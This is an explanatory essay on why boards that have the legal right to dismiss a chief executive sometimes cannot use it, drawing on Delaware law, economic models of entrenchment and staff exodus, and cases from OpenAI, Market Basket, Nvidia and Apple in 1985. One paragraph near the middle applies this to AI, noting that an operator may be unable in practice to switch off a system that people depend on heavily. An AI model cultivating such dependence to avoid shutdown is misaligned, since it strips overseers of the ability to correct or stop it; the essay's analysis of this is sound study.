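# Boards' Power to Dismiss Chief Executives, and Its Limits When the Leader Seems Indispensable

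## The board's right to dismiss and where resistance comes from

A company's board of directors appoints the chief executive and can usually dismiss that person at any time, with or without a reason. This right is clear in law, yet some boards have parted with a chief executive and had the same person back in the job within days or weeks, although no court ordered it.

The best-known example is OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI (2023) announced that Sam Altman would leave his post as chief executive and his seat on the board, and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would stand in. The directors said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, O'Brien (2023) reported. Four days later Altman had the job back, without anyone having to show that his dismissal was unlawful. The law firm WilmerHale then reviewed the episode for OpenAI's new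 board. According to OpenAI's published summary, the old directors had acted within their broad discretion and had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company.

Market Basket, a New England supermarket chain, went through a similar reversal in 2014. The board fired its chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, in June. Employees protested and customers boycotted the stores. Demoulas returned in August after reaching a deal to buy out the rival family shareholders.

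### Shareholders, directors and officers

Shareholders (stockholders, in American usage) own the company and elect its directors. The directors form the board, which oversees the business. Officers, such as the chief executive and the chief financial officer, run it from day to day and answer to the board.

One person can hold all of these roles at once, and founders often do. A founder typically starts with most of the shares, takes a seat on the first board and runs the company, then keeps some of each role as outside investors come in. Nvidia reinstated Huang as president, chief executive and board member in a single announcement. Each role ends in a different way, so a board that can end one may have no power over the others.

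### The default rule in Delaware

More than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated in Delaware, according to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *2025 Annual Report*, so the state's company statute is the starting point for most large American boards.

Under section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, the board manages the company or directs those who do, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Under section 142, the company's bylaws or its board determine how officers are chosen and how long they serve. The section refers to the removal of officers but does not specify who may remove them.

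In *Gorman v. Salamone* (Noble, 2015), the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, held invalid a bylaw that let shareholders remove officers directly. A man who could vote a majority of the company's shares had introduced the bylaw, then used it to oust the chief executive and install himself. The court reasoned that choosing who runs the company is a substantive business decision, which section 141(a) leaves to the board. It also objected that shareholders and the board could go on replacing each other's appointees without end. A majority shareholder who wants a different chief executive should use the votes to change the board. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Removing Directors in Private Companies by Written Consent* (2018) describes a later ruling in which the court held that only the board could hire and fire officers.

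Shareholders, rather than the board, have the power to remove directors. Under section 141(k), the holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove a director with or without cause, that is, whether or not the director has done anything wrong. There are two exceptions. Where the directors' terms are staggered (a "classified" board), shareholders need cause unless the charter provides otherwise. Where shareholders may cast all their votes for one candidate ("cumulative voting"), a large enough minority can protect its own director from removal without cause. Thompson Hine's *Avoiding Tripwires*, a law firm's guide, explains that even strong evidence of misconduct does not allow directors to remove a colleague themselves. They can call a shareholder vote and argue their case. They can also ask a court to remove the director, but only after a felony conviction connected with the director's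 duties or a judgment that the director was disloyal to the company.

A chief executive dismissed by the board can remain a director with a vote. Some companies avoid this with a bylaw that ties the board seat to the office. Others form a committee under section 141(c), which can use most of the board's powers and exclude the dismissed leader from its discussions. OpenAI's directors did not face this problem because they governed a nonprofit with no shareholders, and they removed Altman as chief executive and director at the same time.

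A few directors can be enough to dismiss a chief executive. Unless the charter or bylaws set a different requirement, more than half of the directors make a quorum and a majority of those present decides. On a board of five, three directors can hold a meeting and two of them can pass the motion. Acting without a meeting is harder because section 141(f) requires every director's written consent, and a chief executive who sits on the board can withhold it.

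A chief executive who controls most of the votes and learns of a planned dismissal in time can replace the directors before they meet. *There's Only One Boss*, a note by the law firm Goodwin on a 2026 ruling about the grocery chain Market Basket, says that directors may not mislead the chief executive but need not give enough notice for a counter-attack.

### What a court will review

When a dismissal is contested, Delaware judges first ask whether it was technically valid, meaning that the board held a proper meeting with a quorum, enough directors voted for the dismissal, and nothing in the bylaws prohibited it. They then ask whether the directors fulfilled their duties of loyalty and care.

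The default standard on that second question is the business judgment rule. A judge presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed the decision served the company. Unless the dismissed executive rebuts that presumption, the judge asks only whether the decision was rational, meaning one logical way to pursue the company's aims. In the Market Basket ruling, *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*, Laster (2026) quotes an earlier description of the rule as "something as close to non-review as our law contemplates".

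The presumption is hard to rebut. On a board of three, the executive has to show that at least two directors had a personal stake, lacked independence, failed to take due care or acted in bad faith. Bad faith means intentionally pursuing some purpose other than the company's good, so an honest mistake does not count. If the executive proves this, the directors must show the court that their actions were entirely fair. Delaware also has a middle standard, enhanced scrutiny, for recurring situations in which directors intrude on shareholders' own rights, but Laster found no such situation in the dismissal of a chief executive. How much to investigate before acting is itself a business judgment. Good financial results do not protect the executive, since directors may also consider a refusal to accept oversight or a feud with the owners.

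An employment contract affects what a dismissal costs the company more than whether the dismissal is valid. According to a treatise that Noble quotes, officers without a contract "serve at the pleasure of the board". Officers with one may have a claim to notice, to salary for the rest of a fixed term or to severance, a payment on leaving. If the board breaks the contract, the usual remedy is money, so the executive can still be removed the same day.

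### What a vote leaves untouched

All of this concerns formal authority, the legal right to decide, which here means the right to dismiss. Real authority is effective control over what happens. Different people can hold the two without the minutes showing it. On paper, the unanimous vote by Nvidia's directors to reinstate Huang was as free an exercise of their power as any dismissal.

A dismissal changes who holds an office but leaves at least five other things unchanged: staff loyalty, investors' money, the leader's knowledge and contacts, control of votes or assets, and outside political pressure.

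Staff can resist a dismissal by leaving or threatening to leave. Nearly all of OpenAI's 800 or so employees signed a letter calling for the board to resign and for Altman to return, according to Good Morning America. Microsoft meanwhile announced that it had hired Altman to lead a new AI department. A threat to leave is more believable when the leader already has another job and might take staff along.

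Microsoft had also invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, openly backed Altman, Fortune (2024) reported. A company that will need more capital has to consider its backers' views, whether or not they have a vote. Shareholders in a listed company can also sell their shares, and Nvidia's share price fell sharply before its board changed its mind.

Resistance to dismissal can also come from the leader's knowledge and relationships. According to Nolan, some investors feared that without Huang, Nvidia's investments and its support for the wider AI industry could weaken or collapse. Outside directors are badly placed to judge such fears because much of what they know about the company comes from the chief executive, and relationships with customers or suppliers are hard to value until someone else tries to take them over.

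A chief executive who holds enough votes can resist dismissal more directly. In *Klaassen v. Allegro* (Laster, 2013), Eldon Klaassen held a majority of the voting power in the company whose board had removed him as chief executive. He then signed a written consent that purported to remove two directors, replace them and fill a third seat that was already vacant. Under section 141(k), a person with that many votes can normally choose the directors who will decide whether to keep the chief executive. A dismissed leader can also resist by holding on to the bank mandates or official seal that the company needs to act.

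The statute gives politicians no role, but their influence may still be decisive. President Donald Trump publicly called for Huang's return and later took credit for it, saying, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do" (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, Associated Press). His own account is weak evidence of how much his influence mattered, particularly since the share price also put pressure on the board to reinstate Huang. But Nvidia said that its board had received input from senior levels of the government before it decided.

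Indispensability, in the narrow sense used here, is how much worse off the organisation would be under the best available replacement. A very able leader may therefore be easy to replace if a capable deputy is ready, and a mediocre one may be hard to replace if nobody else understands the business.

Resistance to a dismissal is a separate cost from losing the leader's abilities. Suppose a company is worth 100 under its present leader and 97 under the best replacement the board could find, so the leader's indispensability is 3. If the board thinks that ending the leader's evasion of oversight is worth 10, it should go ahead. But if employees would respond with a strike that costs 20, the board would lose 23 to gain 10 and should hold back, even though the leader is no better at the job. Market Basket lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue to a walkout and boycott after its board validly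 dismissed the chief executive in 2014, yet Laster found it performing well some months after a later board dismissed the same man in 2025. The distinction is less clear when staff leave for good, because the successor then inherits a weaker company. It is still useful because a board can prepare for a strike in different ways than it grooms a successor.

The gap between having the right to dismiss a leader and being able to use it matters to people who study AI for two reasons. First, boards are among the safeguards on AI companies. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) distinguishes the legal right to intervene in such a company from the use of that right. A safety committee at OpenAI can halt the release of a model, and a trust can appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, but it is uncertain how either would act under pressure. Second, a similar gap may exist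 for AI systems themselves. Whoever operates a system normally has the right to switch it off, but may be unable to do so in practice if a hospital or bank depends on it so heavily that staff can't work without it and customers would object strongly to losing it.

### The kinds of evidence

Economic models can show under what conditions a legal right to dismiss will fail to constrain a chief executive, and why a board might rationally give way, but not how common those conditions are. Only case histories supply the order of events and some of the motives. However, writers pick cases for their drama, and they rarely write books about boards that dismissed their chief executives without fuss.

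Large samples of dismissals correct for that. They show how often boards act and what tends to accompany a dismissal, such as poor results or a named successor. But boards choose whom to dismiss and when, so the leaders who go differ from those who stay. The data also omit dismissals that directors never attempted because they expected to lose.

Natural experiments study unplanned events that the board did not choose, such as a chief executive's sudden death. They come closest to measuring indispensability but are a poor guide to resistance, because a leader who has died cannot rally staff or negotiate a return. Researchers often pair them with event studies, which measure how far a share price moved when news broke, beyond what the market's movement would predict. These price movements reflect what investors expected on the day, which may turn out to be wrong.

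Employment and exit contracts show how much each side valued the power to dismiss before or after a fight, but only through the terms they wrote down and disclosed. Attempts to withdraw AI systems are the most directly relevant evidence about AI, but also the scarcest, because people have depended on such systems for only a few years.

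## Economic models of why a right to dismiss may not bind

Economists have offered several explanations for why directors with the legal right to dismiss a chief executive may have no good reason to use it. The chief executive may know more than the directors, have the loyalty of people the company needs, have invested its money in projects that nobody else runs as well, or have used past success to obtain a less demanding board. These explanations rest on different assumptions and differ on which boards are likely to give way.

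### Better information

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) treated real authority as a matter of who knows more. In their model, a principal, such as a board, has the right to choose among several projects that look alike until someone studies them. Both the principal and an agent, such as the chief executive, can study the projects, and the agent can recommend one. The two may prefer different projects. Some projects are so bad that choosing at random would be worse than doing nothing.

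Both sides decide how much effort to put into finding out. Say the board learns the facts with probability E and the chief executive with probability e. A board that knows the facts picks its own favourite, worth B to the company. A board that doesn't know them accepts the recommendation, because the executive's favourite is still worth a fraction α of B on average, while a guess could be disastrous. Before the cost of the board's own research, the company can expect to gain

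E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

The second term covers cases where the chief executive has real authority, which happens with probability (1 − E) × e. If the board knows the facts 20% of the time and the executive 90% of the time, the executive in effect makes 72% of the decisions, although the board could overrule any of them.

Closer supervision can reduce an executive's effort, because an executive who expects the board to overrule a proposal has less reason to look for good ones. Suppose B is 100 and α is 0.6. Raising E from 0.2 to 0.5 would increase the company's expected gain from about 63 to 77 if the executive kept trying as hard. If the executive's e fell to 0.5 in response, the gain would be only 65, and the board would still have to pay for its extra research.

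In the model, agents have more real authority when their principals are overloaded, when decisions are urgent, and often when many owners share the returns, since each may leave the checking to the others. The model concerns projects rather than jobs, but one extension, which Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, comes close to dismissal. The agent goes ahead without approval, and the principal can step in later at a cost. The principal therefore steps in only when the loss from not doing so exceeds that cost. Their examples include the impeachment of a president, and the cost may include a golden parachute, a large payment to a departing executive.

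### Access to people and clients

A company that loses its leader can lose more than knowledge. In *Power in a Theory of the Firm*, Rajan and Zingales (1998) argued that access to a critical resource, which may be a machine, an idea or a person, can be a better way to give people power than ownership. They built on the older idea that power comes from owning assets such as factories, because the owner can stop others from using them. Someone who gets access to a critical resource learns skills that are worth more with the resource than without it, and can then bargain by threatening to withdraw those skills.

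When the resource is a person, the same process ties other people to that person. Rajan and Zingales (2001), in *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*, give the example of the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi. Institutional investors disliked its direction and tried to discipline its chairman, Maurice Saatchi, by limiting his pay. Saatchi left, and many key executives and some important clients followed, because they had grown used to working with him and would have been much less productive without him. The investors had the votes, but much of what they thought they controlled was tied to Saatchi.

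On this view, the directors were at fault long before the argument about pay. They should have helped decide who reported to whom and who saw which clients, so that people came to depend on the agency rather than on its chairman. The theory therefore predicts that two equally gifted leaders can differ greatly in power, and that departing teams gain power as outside finance becomes easier to get, because a team that can raise its own money can replace the equipment it leaves behind.

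### Investments that suit one manager

A leader may also use the company's money to create this dependence deliberately. *Management Entrenchment* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) models a manager who is better than any likely replacement at running one line of business. The manager chooses how much to invest in it, and the company can't get the money back by selling the assets. The manager and the board negotiate pay only after the investment is made. By then the cost is sunk, so the board considers only who can run the assets best from now on.

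Suppose a railway company spends another $100 million on track. The track will bring in $90 million under the present manager and $75 million under the best replacement. The investment loses $10 million, but it widens the gap between what the two managers can earn for the company by $15 million. If the present manager can bargain for a third of that increase, the manager's pay rises by $5 million. A manager who owns 1% of the shares loses only $150,000 as an owner, which is 1% of the investment loss and the pay rise combined. The board may later realise that the track was a mistake and still conclude that it needs this manager to run it.

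The model includes a margin of leniency, C. The board dismisses the manager only if the replacement would earn the company more than C extra. C is near zero for a vigilant board and large for a passive one.

Economists call the underlying problem hold-up, in which one side uses the other's dependence to extract better terms after the other has committed. In earlier work, people who foresee hold-up invest too little, whereas managers in Shleifer and Vishny's model invest too much because the money at risk belongs to shareholders.

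Managers can entrench themselves through promises as well as through investments such as track. A manager might offer valued employees future promotions that no contract records. Those employees then have reason to fear a successor, and some may quit when the manager leaves. Shleifer and Vishny infer that self-interested managers will make sure their departure would be disruptive. They use the same reasoning to explain why a company's shares may jump when its chief executive dies suddenly, even though dismissing them would have been a mistake. After a death, the company keeps many of the executive's relationships and no longer pays for them, whereas a dismissed executive can take them elsewhere.

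Protecting executives from dismissal can sometimes benefit shareholders. In their survey of such models, *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*, Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2008) explain that boards can hold up executives too. If an executive works hard on a project whose value depends on staying in the job, a board that can easily threaten dismissal can then demand a pay cut. An executive who foresees this will not make the effort, so a weaker board can be better for shareholders. *Executive Compensation and the Optimality of Managerial Entrenchment* adds that a manager who is hard to remove has more reason to believe a promise of deferred pay.

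### Bargaining over who sits on the board

The models so far take the directors as given, but a chief executive often has some say in choosing them. *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 1998) models that choice as a bargain. The board sees a period of results and revises its opinion of the chief executive's ability. It then either hires a replacement or negotiates with the incumbent over pay and new directors. Next, the board decides whether to put effort into learning more about the person in charge, which a more independent board is more inclined to do, and then it has another chance to dismiss.

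The chief executive enjoys the job and gains nothing from closer scrutiny, and so wants a less independent board. The executive's bargaining power comes from seeming better than potential successors. Good results therefore lead to weaker supervision, while an executive with poor results is likely to lose the job before any negotiation.

Directors would give up some independence before they would give up money, because they already regard their present independence as about right. A small loss of independence therefore does them almost no harm, whereas every extra dollar of pay costs a full dollar from the start. The trouble comes later, if the executive's performance declines and the board has become less inclined to monitor it.

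### When dismissal pays

A simple calculation shows how these forces combine. Suppose a company is worth 100 under its present chief executive and would be worth 108 under the best available successor. The transition costs 3 and severance costs 1. If staff stay, the board gains 108 − 100 − 3 − 1 = 4 by dismissing. If they leave en masse, the company loses 40. With p as the probability of a mass departure, the average gain from dismissal is

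4 − 40p,

which is positive only if p is below 4/40, or 10%. The successor is clearly better, yet a fairly small risk of an exodus is enough to protect the incumbent.

The table gives the highest probability of an exodus at which the board breaks even, for three successors and three sizes of exodus.

| Company's value under the successor | Exodus costs 20 | Exodus costs 40 | Exodus costs 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
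| 106 | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 108 | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 112 | 40% | 20% | 10% |

Finding a successor worth 112 instead of 108 doubles the threshold, as does halving the damage, for instance by making sure that more than one person knows each client. If the successor is worth 104 or less, the board gains nothing by dismissing, however loyal the staff are to the company. If the successor is worth more than 144, the threat of an exodus would not deter the board, because it would gain by dismissing even if the exodus were certain.

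Each model concerns a different part of this calculation. A board that relies on the chief executive for information may not know about the 108. Investments that suit the incumbent narrow the gap between 100 and 108, and staff or clients who are attached to the leader personally raise the 40. A board that has bargained away its independence may never make the calculation.

The calculation also assumes that a dismissal is final. If the directors can take the leader back before anyone has left, they lose less from a failed attempt, say 10 in standing and concessions. The board gains 4 if staff accept the dismissal, so dismissal has a positive expected value as long as p is below about 29%. But staff who expect the board to back down have more reason to resist, which raises p.

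### Staff departures as a coordination problem

The probability of an exodus depends on what employees expect of one another. Suppose staying is worth 10 to each employee if all the others stay. This value falls steadily as others leave, because projects stall and the company's shares lose value, and it reaches 4 if they all go. A job elsewhere is worth 6. Everyone staying and everyone leaving are both stable outcomes, because nobody gains by being the only one to choose differently. The tipping point is two-thirds, and an employee who expects a larger share of the others to go does better by leaving too.

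An employee who expects only a third of colleagues to leave will stay. A public letter signed by 90% of them can quickly change that expectation, and everyone who reads it knows that the others can read it too. The letter that OpenAI's staff signed in 2023 could have had this effect even if it changed nobody's opinion of the dismissal. An offer from another company to hire the whole staff instead makes leaving more attractive. If the job elsewhere is worth 8 rather than 6, the tipping point falls from two-thirds to one-third.

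*Worker Runs* (Hoffmann and Vladimirov, 2025) presents a full model of such departures and compares them to bank runs. In the model, a company hires workers who are hard to replace, and a shock then changes its prospects. Each departure makes the remaining workers' project less likely to succeed, which reduces the value of their shares and bonuses. They may all leave a sound company even though each would have been better off if everyone had stayed. The paper cites a study of more than 10 million workers in which one resignation in a team was associated with a 9% higher probability of further resignations. That is consistent with contagion, but a bad manager or a wave of outside offers could produce the same pattern.

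Pay can make a run less likely. In one of Hoffmann and Vladimirov's examples, a company has 100 shares and promises 50 more to each of two workers if they stay long enough. If both stay, each ends up with 25% of the company. If one leaves and forfeits the shares, the other's stake rises to 33%. The remaining worker is then worse off only if the company loses more than a quarter of its value. A company can also guarantee some workers a fixed wage high enough to keep them whatever the others do, which gives everyone else less reason to worry that colleagues will leave.

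A model with two stable outcomes can't predict which one will happen. Economists sometimes address this with a "global game", in which people have slightly different private information. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) applies the method to health workers in Britain who must decide whether to back a colleague who has reported a problem. Each worker has a slightly different impression of how serious the problem is, and this small uncertainty leads to a single cut-off, with only those who think the problem is worse than that backing the colleague. Someone exactly at the cut-off thinks every level of support from the others is equally likely.

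In the staff example, an employee at the cut-off would expect half of the others to leave on average, which makes staying worth 7. Staff would therefore stay if the job elsewhere was worth 6 and leave if it was worth 8. The offer from another company could determine whether they stay or leave, even though both outcomes looked stable before and after it. A public letter makes this prediction less reliable, because it gives everyone the same information at once.

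### Threats that work and threats that are bluffs

In *Owning What Can Quit*, Cumming (2026) models a publisher that owns an academic journal and wants to replace its editor. The rest of the editorial board can threaten to resign and found a rival journal. The threat is credible if they would be better off leaving than staying under the new editor. It succeeds if the publisher would also lose more from their departure than it would gain from the new editor. A publisher that knows both conditions hold drops its plan before anyone resigns. Mass resignations happen when the publisher values the change more than the reputation it will lose, or when it has misjudged the editors.

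A threat is a bluff when the people making it would be worse off carrying it out. Suppose a journal's editors threaten to leave and start a new one over a change that would make them 5 worse off if they stayed. The new journal would bring them 12 but cost 20 to set up, so they would be 8 worse off if they left, and they should stay. If a scholarly society offers to host the new journal, cutting the set-up cost to 10, they would gain 2 by leaving, and the threat becomes credible even if they are no angrier than before.

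Directors facing a similar threat can't see these numbers. Signing a letter is much easier than resigning, and some people will sign because their colleagues have. Employees who would forfeit valuable shares are more likely to be bluffing than those with an equally good offer in hand. However, a threat can work even if directors think it is probably a bluff. With the 10% threshold in the dismissal example, directors who are 85% sure that their staff are bluffing should still back down, because that leaves a 15% chance that the threat is real.

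Cumming tested the model on 57 mass resignations at journals between 2015 and 2026. Owners backed down after the resignations in only three cases, all disputes over individual papers, and in none of the 19 cases that involved replacing an editor. At the *European Law Journal* in 2018, by contrast, the publisher withdrew an appointment before the board resigned. This fits the idea that a threat works only before people carry it out. But a list of mass resignations leaves out most threats that succeeded, and journal editors are usually not the publisher's employees. A company whose whole staff is about to stop work has more to lose in the first week than a publisher with a backlog of accepted papers.

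### Predictions that could fail

The main objection to these models is that they can explain almost any outcome afterwards. If a board dismisses its chief executive, the risk of an exodus must have been below the threshold, if it doesn't, the risk must have been above it, and if it dismisses and then reverses the decision, it must have learned something. These outcomes are evidence for the models only if someone estimated the risk and the threshold beforehand.

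The economists concede much of this criticism. Adams and colleagues complain of "anything goes" conclusions in theory. Even whether a larger board makes more effort in total depends on the exact form of the equations. Aghion and Tirole admit that real authority is hard to measure. Counting how often a board overrules its chief executive is not a reliable measure, because an executive who expects a refusal may never make the proposal. Shleifer and Vishny saw no easy way to rule out the rival view that managers simply do what they enjoy.

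Cumming's study illustrates the difficulty. The model implies that editors should leave more often when starting a new journal costs less, yet the share of resignations that led to a new journal was the same before and after 2023. The model is still consistent with this result, because lower startup costs should also deter publishers from provoking the editors most likely to leave, so the observed share could move either way.

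The firmer predictions of Hermalin and Weisbach's model are that boards become less independent the longer a chief executive serves, especially after good results, and more independent when a new one arrives. Graham, Kim and Leary (2020), in *CEO-board dynamics*, found all three patterns in American data from 1920 to 2011. Tenure had only a small effect, though, much smaller than boards' tendency to keep the same level of independence. The study also found that when companies hired a chief executive from outside, independence fell at first and rose later. The model does not easily explain this, because a newcomer has no record at the company to bargain with. Bargaining probably does affect board independence, but it explains only a small part of why boards differ.

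Shleifer and Vishny's theory implies that managers who own more of the company should waste less of its money on entrenching themselves. It also implies that selling a division should almost always raise the seller's share price, while buying one often lowers the buyer's. The coordination argument predicts that after a dismissal either nearly all the staff leave or only a few do, so it would be undermined if the share leaving commonly fell somewhere in between. If the threshold calculation describes how boards decide, boards with a capable successor ready should dismiss more often than boards without one after equally poor results.

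## Apple and Steve Jobs, 1985

When Apple Computer's board took Steve Jobs's job away in 1985, the company already had a chief executive, John Sculley, whom Jobs had recruited from Pepsi two years earlier. Jobs, who had founded Apple with Steve Wozniak in the 1970s, was chairman of the board, the largest shareholder and general manager of the division that made the Macintosh computer. Pollack (1985) noted in *The Restructuring of Apple Computer* that Jobs was in a sense Sculley's boss, but as a division head he was also Sculley's subordinate.

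### The quarrel over the Macintosh

Apple launched the Macintosh in January 1984. Jobs's division planned to sell 150,000 over the following Christmas season and fell about 50,000 short. Sales averaged 19,000 a month in the first three months of 1985, then dropped further. Apple's quarterly profit fell from $46 million to $10 million, according to *Behind the Fall of Steve Jobs* (Uttal, 1985), a Fortune cover story that relied heavily on anonymous insiders. Most of the profit came from the older Apple II, whose marketing staff Jobs had once addressed as the "dull and boring product division".

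Jobs wanted to cut the Macintosh's price, keep advertising it heavily and give the Apple II less emphasis. Sculley thought Apple could not afford both the lower price and the advertising. Sculley told Greelish (*John Sculley*, 2012) that he had warned Jobs he would take the matter to the board, and that Jobs had not believed him. The directors asked Mike Markkula, the vice chairman and an early partner in the company, to question Apple's executives. After about ten days, Markkula reported that Sculley was right.

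The dispute reached a crisis at a board meeting on 10 and 11 April. Mac History's *Showdown at Apple* quotes Andy Hertzfeld, one of the Macintosh's creators, who recalled that the directors hoped to move Jobs into a role as a product visionary, but that Jobs lobbied them to remove Sculley instead. The board backed Sculley and decided that Jobs would give up the Macintosh division. It set no date, and Jobs seems to have taken this as a reprieve.

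In May Jobs sounded out directors, executives and his own aides about removing Sculley. Sculley found out almost at once and confronted him in front of the executive committee on 24 May. The committee spent three hours looking for a role for Jobs and did not find one. That afternoon Jobs tearfully told his staff that he was resigning, and they talked him out of it. He invited Markkula to dinner the following Monday to hear the Macintosh managers' case, but by the next evening Sculley had told Jobs that he would have no operating role. On 31 May Apple announced a reorganisation that abolished the separate product divisions and left Jobs with only the chairmanship.

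### NeXT and the lawsuit

Apple moved Jobs to a building across the street, which he nicknamed Siberia, and most management reports stopped reaching him. He told Lubenow (1985), in *Jobs Talks About His Rise and Fall*, that he had called the senior executives to offer his help and none ever called back. *Showdown in Silicon Valley* (Gelman, Rogers and colleagues, 1985) reported Sculley's version, in which he repeatedly offered Jobs research projects but Jobs insisted on an operating position. In July, though, Sculley told securities analysts there was no role for Jobs in running the company "either today or in the future", according to a newspaper report reproduced in Technologizer's *Steve Jobs Steps Down the First Time* (2011).

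On 12 September Jobs told the board that he planned to start a company making computers for universities and would take a few Apple people with him. The directors considered buying 10% of it. Early the next morning he gave Sculley the names of the five employees who would join him. They included Rich Page, an engineer who had been designing a new computer for Apple, and Dan'l Lewin, who managed its education marketing. Sculley said the board felt deceived because Jobs had promised to take only junior people who were not working on anything important. Jobs resigned as chairman on 17 September, and the new company became NeXT.

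Apple sued Jobs and Page six days later. In its complaint, the company accused Jobs of "secretly scheming" to use company research, of recruiting staff while he was still chairman, and of lying to the directors, as Gray (1985) reported in *Apple Sues Jobs, Charging Misuse Of Firm's Research*. Jobs denied that he would use any Apple secrets. The two sides settled in January 1986, before any court decided who was right.

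Under the settlement reported in Pollack (1986), *Steven Jobs Settles Suit Filed by Apple*, NeXT would sell no computers before July 1987, and Apple could inspect NeXT's prototypes and take any complaint to an arbitrator. The delay did not hurt NeXT, which was not planning to sell anything until that autumn. Jobs also agreed not to hire Apple employees for six months or solicit them for a year. By his own account in Pollack (1985), *Jobs Calls Apple Suit 'a Shock'*, he had already offered the same limits in September. He had hired six more former Apple employees by the time of the settlement, so the lawsuit seems to have gained Apple very little on recruitment.

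### Fired or resigned

Sculley has maintained that Jobs was "never actually fired". AppleInsider's *Former Apple CEO John Sculley says he never fired co-founder Steve Jobs* quotes Jobs telling Stanford's graduating students in 2005, "And then I got fired". Their positions were nearly reversed in 1985, when Jobs asked Apple to make clear that the decision to resign as chairman "was mine", in the letter published as *I am but 30 and want still to contribute and achieve* (Jobs, 1985).

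Jobs lost two positions at Apple in 1985. The board dismissed him as head of the Macintosh division in the spring, and he resigned as chairman in September. It is less clear whether he resigned under threat. *Steve Jobs vs. Apple* (Wise, 1985) reports that Apple's executives were discussing whether to force him off the board, and Jobs complained of press reports to that effect in his resignation letter. But he also wrote that he had offered to resign on 12 September, before the dispute over the five employees, and that the board had asked him to wait a week.

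Apple sent Jobs's resignation letter back because it mentioned the chairmanship but not his seat as a director, as Eckhouse (1985) reported in *It's Final*. The board could not normally remove him as a director, so it needed his written resignation from that seat.

### Why the removal held

Jobs never got his division back, and nobody at Apple seems to have come close to reversing the decision. One reason was continuity at the top, which meant the board knew who would do each job once he was removed. Sculley had run Apple for two years. Delbert Yocam and William Campbell, who took over most of the operations, already ran the Apple II division and the sales force. Gassée, the head of Apple France, whom Jobs had helped recruit as his own eventual replacement, took charge of product development.

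Jobs also lacked the votes to replace the directors. He held 11.3% of the shares and Markkula held 9%. Even with every insider's support, he would have had only about 25%, according to *Information Processing*, a July 1985 Business Week report. Unlike Klaassen, who had a majority, Jobs could only try to persuade the board, and he had failed to do so in April. "My vote was just one vote," he told Lubenow.

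Senior managers' support for Sculley is less clear than later retellings suggest. Markkula's inquiry favoured Sculley, and Pollack reported that the newer managers had urged that Jobs be removed from operations. Yet Uttal's sources said that Yocam and Campbell found the meeting on 24 May excruciating because they felt unable to speak up for either man. Sculley did not need them to speak up for him because he already had the board's backing. Jobs needed executives willing to say that they would not work under Sculley, but even his closest aides promised to stick with him "with more reluctance than enthusiasm".

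Loyalty to Jobs was also concentrated in the Macintosh division, which brought in about $500 million in 1984. The Apple II division brought in nearly $1 billion, and its staff resented the Macintosh team's perks and publicity. In terms of the coordination model, an Apple II employee had little reason to expect most colleagues to leave with Jobs and some reason to be glad that he had gone. Only one of his top aides, the engineering director Robert Belleville, resigned at once in May. By January, 11 people had left for NeXT, five of them in September, from a company with more than 4,300.

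The number was small partly because Jobs had few places to offer. Wise reported that several of the original Macintosh staff were sorry Jobs had not taken them. In May he had no company for them to join, and in September his new company had no product, business plan or office. No large rival had offered to hire everyone who wanted to follow him. Jobs's group also promised Apple that there would be no further resignations, so he was not using the threat of an exodus to bargain for his old job.

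Investors gave the board no reason to back down. Apple's shares rose by $1 when Jobs's resignation became known, adding about $60 million to the company's value. This is a raw price change, not the result of an event study, and it may partly reflect relief that the feud was over. The share price had hit a multi-year low in June, but Apple was announcing layoffs and its first quarterly loss at the time. The company also had about $190 million in cash and no long-term debt, so no outside financier could demand Jobs's return as a condition of further funding.

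Apple removed Jobs in stages, which had both advantages and risks. By September Campbell could tell a reporter that the company had been without Jobs for most of four months and was "doing just fine". Employees and investors no longer had to guess what Apple would be like without him. But the delays also gave Jobs time to try to oust Sculley, in the weeks between the April resolution and the reorganisation, and to plan NeXT, during a summer as a chairman with nothing to do. One longtime Apple executive told Gelman and colleagues that replacing the people Jobs took with him would delay projects by two to three months.

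These conditions all favored the board, so the case cannot show which was essential, although Jobs's lack of a majority probably mattered most.

### Apple without Jobs

Apple shrank before it recovered, announcing in June 1985 that it would cut 1,200 jobs and close three of its six factories. Its revenue had been $1.5 billion in the 1984 financial year, and Pollack expected no more than $1.9 billion for 1985, well below Apple's own forecast.

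Macintosh sales revived in 1986 thanks to desktop publishing, which let small offices lay out and print their own pages. Apple-History's *Company History* credits Apple's LaserWriter printer together with a program called PageMaker. In 1987 Apple released the expandable Macintosh II and was shipping 50,000 Macintoshes a month, more than two and a half times the rate of early 1985. By the summer of 1988 Sculley was a business celebrity, signing copies of his memoir for admirers, but *Celebrity Chief* (Schlender, 1988) also reported critics who thought it was hype and named new products as his big challenge.

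As late as 1989, Microsoft's rival Windows software looked as though it might flop, but it did not. Sculley told Greelish that, as he remembered it, the Macintosh was the world's best-selling personal computer when he left in 1993, with 8.3% of the market, and Apple was the most profitable computer maker. The board still forced him out as chief executive that June. He became a chairman without duties, much as Jobs had been, and resigned four months later.

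Apple then licensed its software to other manufacturers, which Sculley had refused to do, and brought out a confusing number of models. In 1995 it finally lost a long copyright case against Microsoft over the look of Windows. By 1996, according to Thomson Reuters, Apple appeared to be in danger of failing. It then bought NeXT, whose software became the basis for its later computers. In February 1997 it announced that Jobs and Wozniak would advise its chairman, Gilbert Amelio (MPR, 1997). Jobs became interim chief executive on 16 September 1997, almost exactly twelve years after he resigned.

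### Was the board wrong?

The popular verdict is that the decision against Jobs was a mistake. Weber (2010), written just after Apple overtook Microsoft as the world's most valuable technology company, placed it in "the annals of blown calls". A Washington Post columnist quoted by Technologizer had already called it a "potentially fatal blunder" in August 1985.

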